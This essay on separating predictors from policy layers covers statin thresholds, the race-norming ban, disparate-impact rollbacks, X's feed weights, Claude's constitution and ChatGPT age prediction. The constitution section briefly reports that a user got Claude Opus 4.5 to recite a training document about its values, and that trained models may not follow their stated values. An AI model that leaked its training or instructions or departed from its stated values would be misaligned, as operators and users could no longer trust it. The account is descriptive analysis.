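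*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that PREVENT still underestimates risk in people who don't take statins, and that the old equations were closer for most of them. A likely reason is that many patients in modern health records start a statin during follow-up. Suppose a group of patients has an untreated risk of 6%, and half of them start a statin that cuts their risk by 35%. The group's observed risk is then 4.95%. A predictor trained on these records would put a similar new patient just below the 5% threshold, although their untreated risk is above it. The predictor's estimates would then partly reflect the old treatment policy, even though nobody wrote that policy into the training objective.

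### Laws against adjusting scores by group

American employers, unlike panels of cardiologists, are not free to set whatever thresholds they like. The US Department of Labor supplied state employment offices with a test called the General Aptitude Test Battery. Under a practice called race-norming, the offices ranked applicants only against others of the same racial or ethnic group. If a raw score of 300 was better than 60% of scores in one group and 75% in another, an employer saw a 60 for an applicant from the first group who scored 300 and a 75 for one from the second.

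In 1989 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences called adjusting scores on an employment test by race scientifically justified, because the test predicted job performance only modestly and its errors screened out a larger share of capable minority workers than of capable white workers. Two years later Congress banned the practice with almost no opposition. The law (U.S. Code, 2011) forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, or to "use different cutoff scores" for different groups.

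The ban took effect on 21 November 1991. Before the end of the year, JTA's *ADL Hails Ban on Race-norming* (1991) reported that the Labor Department had told state offices and contractors to stop adjusting scores. The department kept the test. The offices complied quickly because they only had to drop the adjustment, which came after scoring.

But the law also prohibits setting a separate threshold for each group, which in theory is the way to meet a fairness rule with the least loss to other goals. If the two groups in the earlier hospital example were job applicants and the risks were test scores, thresholds of 15% and 7% would be illegal. An employer who wanted more equal results would have to look for a different test, or a model with smaller differences between groups. In this area the law may therefore lead employers to build their preferences into the predictor instead of the policy,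 which reduces accuracy more.

Training a model to produce equal results isn't clearly lawful either. The next paragraph of the same statute bars race or sex from being a motivating factor in any employment practice, and a court might apply that to the choice of a training objective. Building a preference into a model's weights makes it harder to detect, but that isn't a good reason to consider it lawful.

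Employers also face claims of *disparate impact*, which arise when a practice that looks neutral excludes one group much more than another without a good enough reason. Lenders faced the same kind of claim until 2026. The federal regulation on equal access to credit had included an "effects test" of this kind since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from the National Consumer Law Center. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removed the test.

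Lenders had 90 days to prepare before the rule took effect on 21 July. By then, several organisations had sued. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that the two sides will exchange written arguments until January 2027. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two more organisations filed a second case on 29 October. A lender that stops testing its models for disparate impact may have to resume if either court strikes down the rule.

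State law can also differ from federal law. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender with a separate policy layer could use the same predictor everywhere and apply different rules in New Jersey. That would be little help if the association is right, because no version of the policy layer could then comply with both state and federal law.

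Employment rules are changing in the same direction. On 16 October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent a final rule for White House review that would withdraw most of its 1978 guidance on how to identify disparate impact and validate a test. The commission planned for the withdrawal to take effect in January 2027. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), employers would still be liable because disparate-impact claims rest on the statute. But they would lose what National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes as a safe harbour, which gave employers some protection in court if they had validated a test in the approved way.

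A separate proposal would end the duty to keep data for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. An employer without such data can't check whether a predictor is calibrated within each group, or work out how a policy layer should correct for differences between groups, even where the law would allow the correction.

### Weights on predicted reactions

Social media companies can change their policy layers more freely, and they do so often. The "For You" feed on X ranks posts with a model that predicts how likely the viewer is to react to each one in various ways. According to the code that X publishes, the final score is a weighted combination of these probabilities:

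score = w_like · p_like + w_reply · p_reply + w_report · p_report + …

The predictor supplies each probability p, and the company sets each weight w. A positive weight raises the ranking of posts that are likely to provoke the reaction, and a negative weight lowers it.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code, discusses a popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes. With a like weighted at 0.5, that would imply a weight of −234 for a report. The claim confuses probabilities with counts. The formula multiplies the weight of a report by the usually tiny chance that this particular viewer will report the post, rather than subtracting 234 points for each report.

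The following example uses those two weights with invented probabilities and two possible weights for a reply:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score, reply weight 1 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.037 | 0.077 |
| B | 4% | 3% | 0.01% | 0.027 | 0.147 |
| C | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | −0.154 | −0.034 |

Raising the reply weight moves post B above post A, although the model's predictions for this viewer haven't changed. Post C is last in both columns because it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reported. Because reports carry such a large weight, the predictor has to be accurate about very rare events. If it overestimated the chance of a report on post A by a tenth of a percentage point, A would drop from first to last at the lower reply weight.

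The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* analyses a formula that X published when it was still called Twitter. It notes that platforms tend to change their weights frequently, so a published table of weights soon goes out of date. It also notes that the formula apparently didn't use predictions of passive behaviour, such as pausing over a post, so Twitter couldn't have rewarded or penalised pausing by changing the weights alone.

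In January 2026, Elon Musk promised to publish X's new ranking code within seven days and again every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the first release to 20 January, ten days after the promise. A release in May added new sources of posts, including advertisements and suggested accounts. These sources matter as much as the weights, because the system can only rank posts it has retrieved.

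Publishing the code doesn't necessarily reveal the policy. Glitchwire's *X open sources its algorithm again* criticises a release for leaving out the exact weights. The blog post does give figures, so the two accounts may concern different releases. Someone who has the formula without the weights knows which reactions the model predicts, but not whether the feed favours arguments or likes.

The weights can also affect the predictor over time. If X raises the weight on replies, people see more posts that provoke replies. Their reactions presumably become training data for the next version of the model. The predictions stay the same on the day of the change, but they may no longer be calibrated a few months later, when viewers have grown used to a different feed.

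### A constitution trained into the weights

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It relies less on rigid rules and more on principles with reasons, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the text directly in training to generate synthetic data and rank responses.

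The clearest evidence that the policy is in the weights appeared before the official publication. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values. The document wasn't in the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model at the start of each conversation. Askell, who works at Anthropic, soon confirmed that the company had used it in training.

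It is hard to give the constitution a starting date as a policy, because it reaches users only through models that Anthropic has trained on it, and a business that stays with an older Claude model keeps that model's training. The credit rule, by contrast, took effect for every lender on 21 July. Anyone trying to find out which policy shaped a given answer would need to know the model's version and which text Anthropic used to train it, and can't learn either from the constitution's publication date.

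Length is one obstacle to putting the constitution in the prompt, where it could be changed whenever necessary. Willison puts the constitution at over 35,000 tokens, so a service that handled a million requests a day would have to process another 35 billion tokens daily, minus any savings from storing and reusing part of the work. A policy-reading guard such as OpenAI's, which works best with short policies, would also have difficulty with a document this long.

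The constitution's content is a bigger obstacle, because much of it concerns character and judgment. These affect every sentence Claude writes and would be difficult to express as a list of violations that a guard could check, as it can check for weapon instructions. Anthropic uses both designs where a rule is narrow enough. For example, it trains Claude not to help with biological weapons and also enforces that ban with separate classifiers. If it redrew the rule, it would have to update both Claude and the classifiers.

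Training does not guarantee that the model follows the constitution. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to the document's ideals, and a model can recite the document without following it. Anthropic's later research on trained-in values gives reason to take the warning seriously, since the results were mixed in unfamiliar situations.

### A predicted age that selects the policy

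OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* describes a plan to predict whether each ChatGPT user is over or under 18 and apply a different written policy to each group. For users under 18, ChatGPT would block graphic sexual content, and OpenAI might involve the police in rare cases of acute distress.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT users on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later because of regional requirements (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). On 18 August, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a separate version of the service with stronger protections and more parental controls. The system automatically places users in this version if it estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17.

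The policy layer in this case has two parts, a threshold on the predicted age and separate rules for users above and below it. OpenAI can change either part without changing the other. The August launch changed the rules for teenagers, which in principle required no new age predictor. If OpenAI improves the predictor, it needn't rewrite those rules, although it should recheck the threshold.

When the system isn't confident about a user's age, OpenAI gives them the safer experience. This implies that the company considers it worse to treat a teenager as an adult than to treat an adult as a teenager. If it were nine times as bad, then under the threshold formula the system should apply the teenage rules to anyone with at least a 10% chance of being under 18.

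A low threshold sends many adults to the teenage version. Suppose that 100,000 of a million users are under 18, and that the system catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the adults. It places 95,000 teenagers and 90,000 adults under the teenage rules, so nearly half of the people under those rules are there by mistake. These numbers are invented, but something similar happens whenever the target group is a small minority and the threshold is low.

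OpenAI lets adults who are mistaken for teenagers appeal by verifying their age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can change over time, so an adult who has always used the ordinary version may suddenly move to the teenage one. The user then receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Once verification succeeds, the verified age replaces the prediction and ChatGPT removes the restrictions.

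The appeal corrects only one kind of error, because an adult placed in the teenage version has a reason to verify their age, while a 16-year-old placed in the adult version has a reason not to. If OpenAI judged its predictor by appeals, it would learn of many adults misclassified as teenagers but few teenagers misclassified as adults, and might conclude that the threshold was too low. To measure the second kind of error, it would have to establish the ages of some users classed as adults, which means asking people for proof of age when nothing suggests they need to give it.

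A model could instead learn to infer a user's age from the conversation and adapt its answers, with no separate prediction or threshold. This might handle borderline cases better, by treating a probable 17-year-old differently from a probable 13-year-old. But an adult who got a restricted answer couldn't easily tell whether age was the reason and would have no obvious way to use proof of age to correct the mistake, whereas a separate prediction and threshold would give them a specific decision to contest.

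### What the other design would have done

Case reports record that an organisation changed a layer, and sometimes how quickly, but they rarely show how the alternative would have performed. The statin case comes closest, because researchers could apply the old and new rules to the same 2,747 survey participants and count the differences. Both systems in that comparison, however, keep prediction separate from policy. The comparison doesn't include a model that was trained to reproduce the 2018 treatment decisions and would have needed retraining in 2026.

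How long a change took is also a poor measure of the design. After PREVENT was introduced, doctors waited more than two years for a cholesterol guideline with matching thresholds. Changing the numbers in a calculator is quick, so most of that time presumably went into reviewing evidence and reaching agreement. A model with embedded preferences would have required the same work. The employment offices stopped adjusting scores within weeks because Congress had already made the decision.

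In Claude's case, a fair comparison would need at least three systems built from the same base model: one trained on the old constitution, one trained on the new, and one trained on the old but given the new text in its prompt. Testers could give all three the same requests, including some where the two constitutions call for different answers and some where they agree. Only the developer has the means to do this at full scale, and a company that has already chosen its design has little commercial reason to pay for the alternative.
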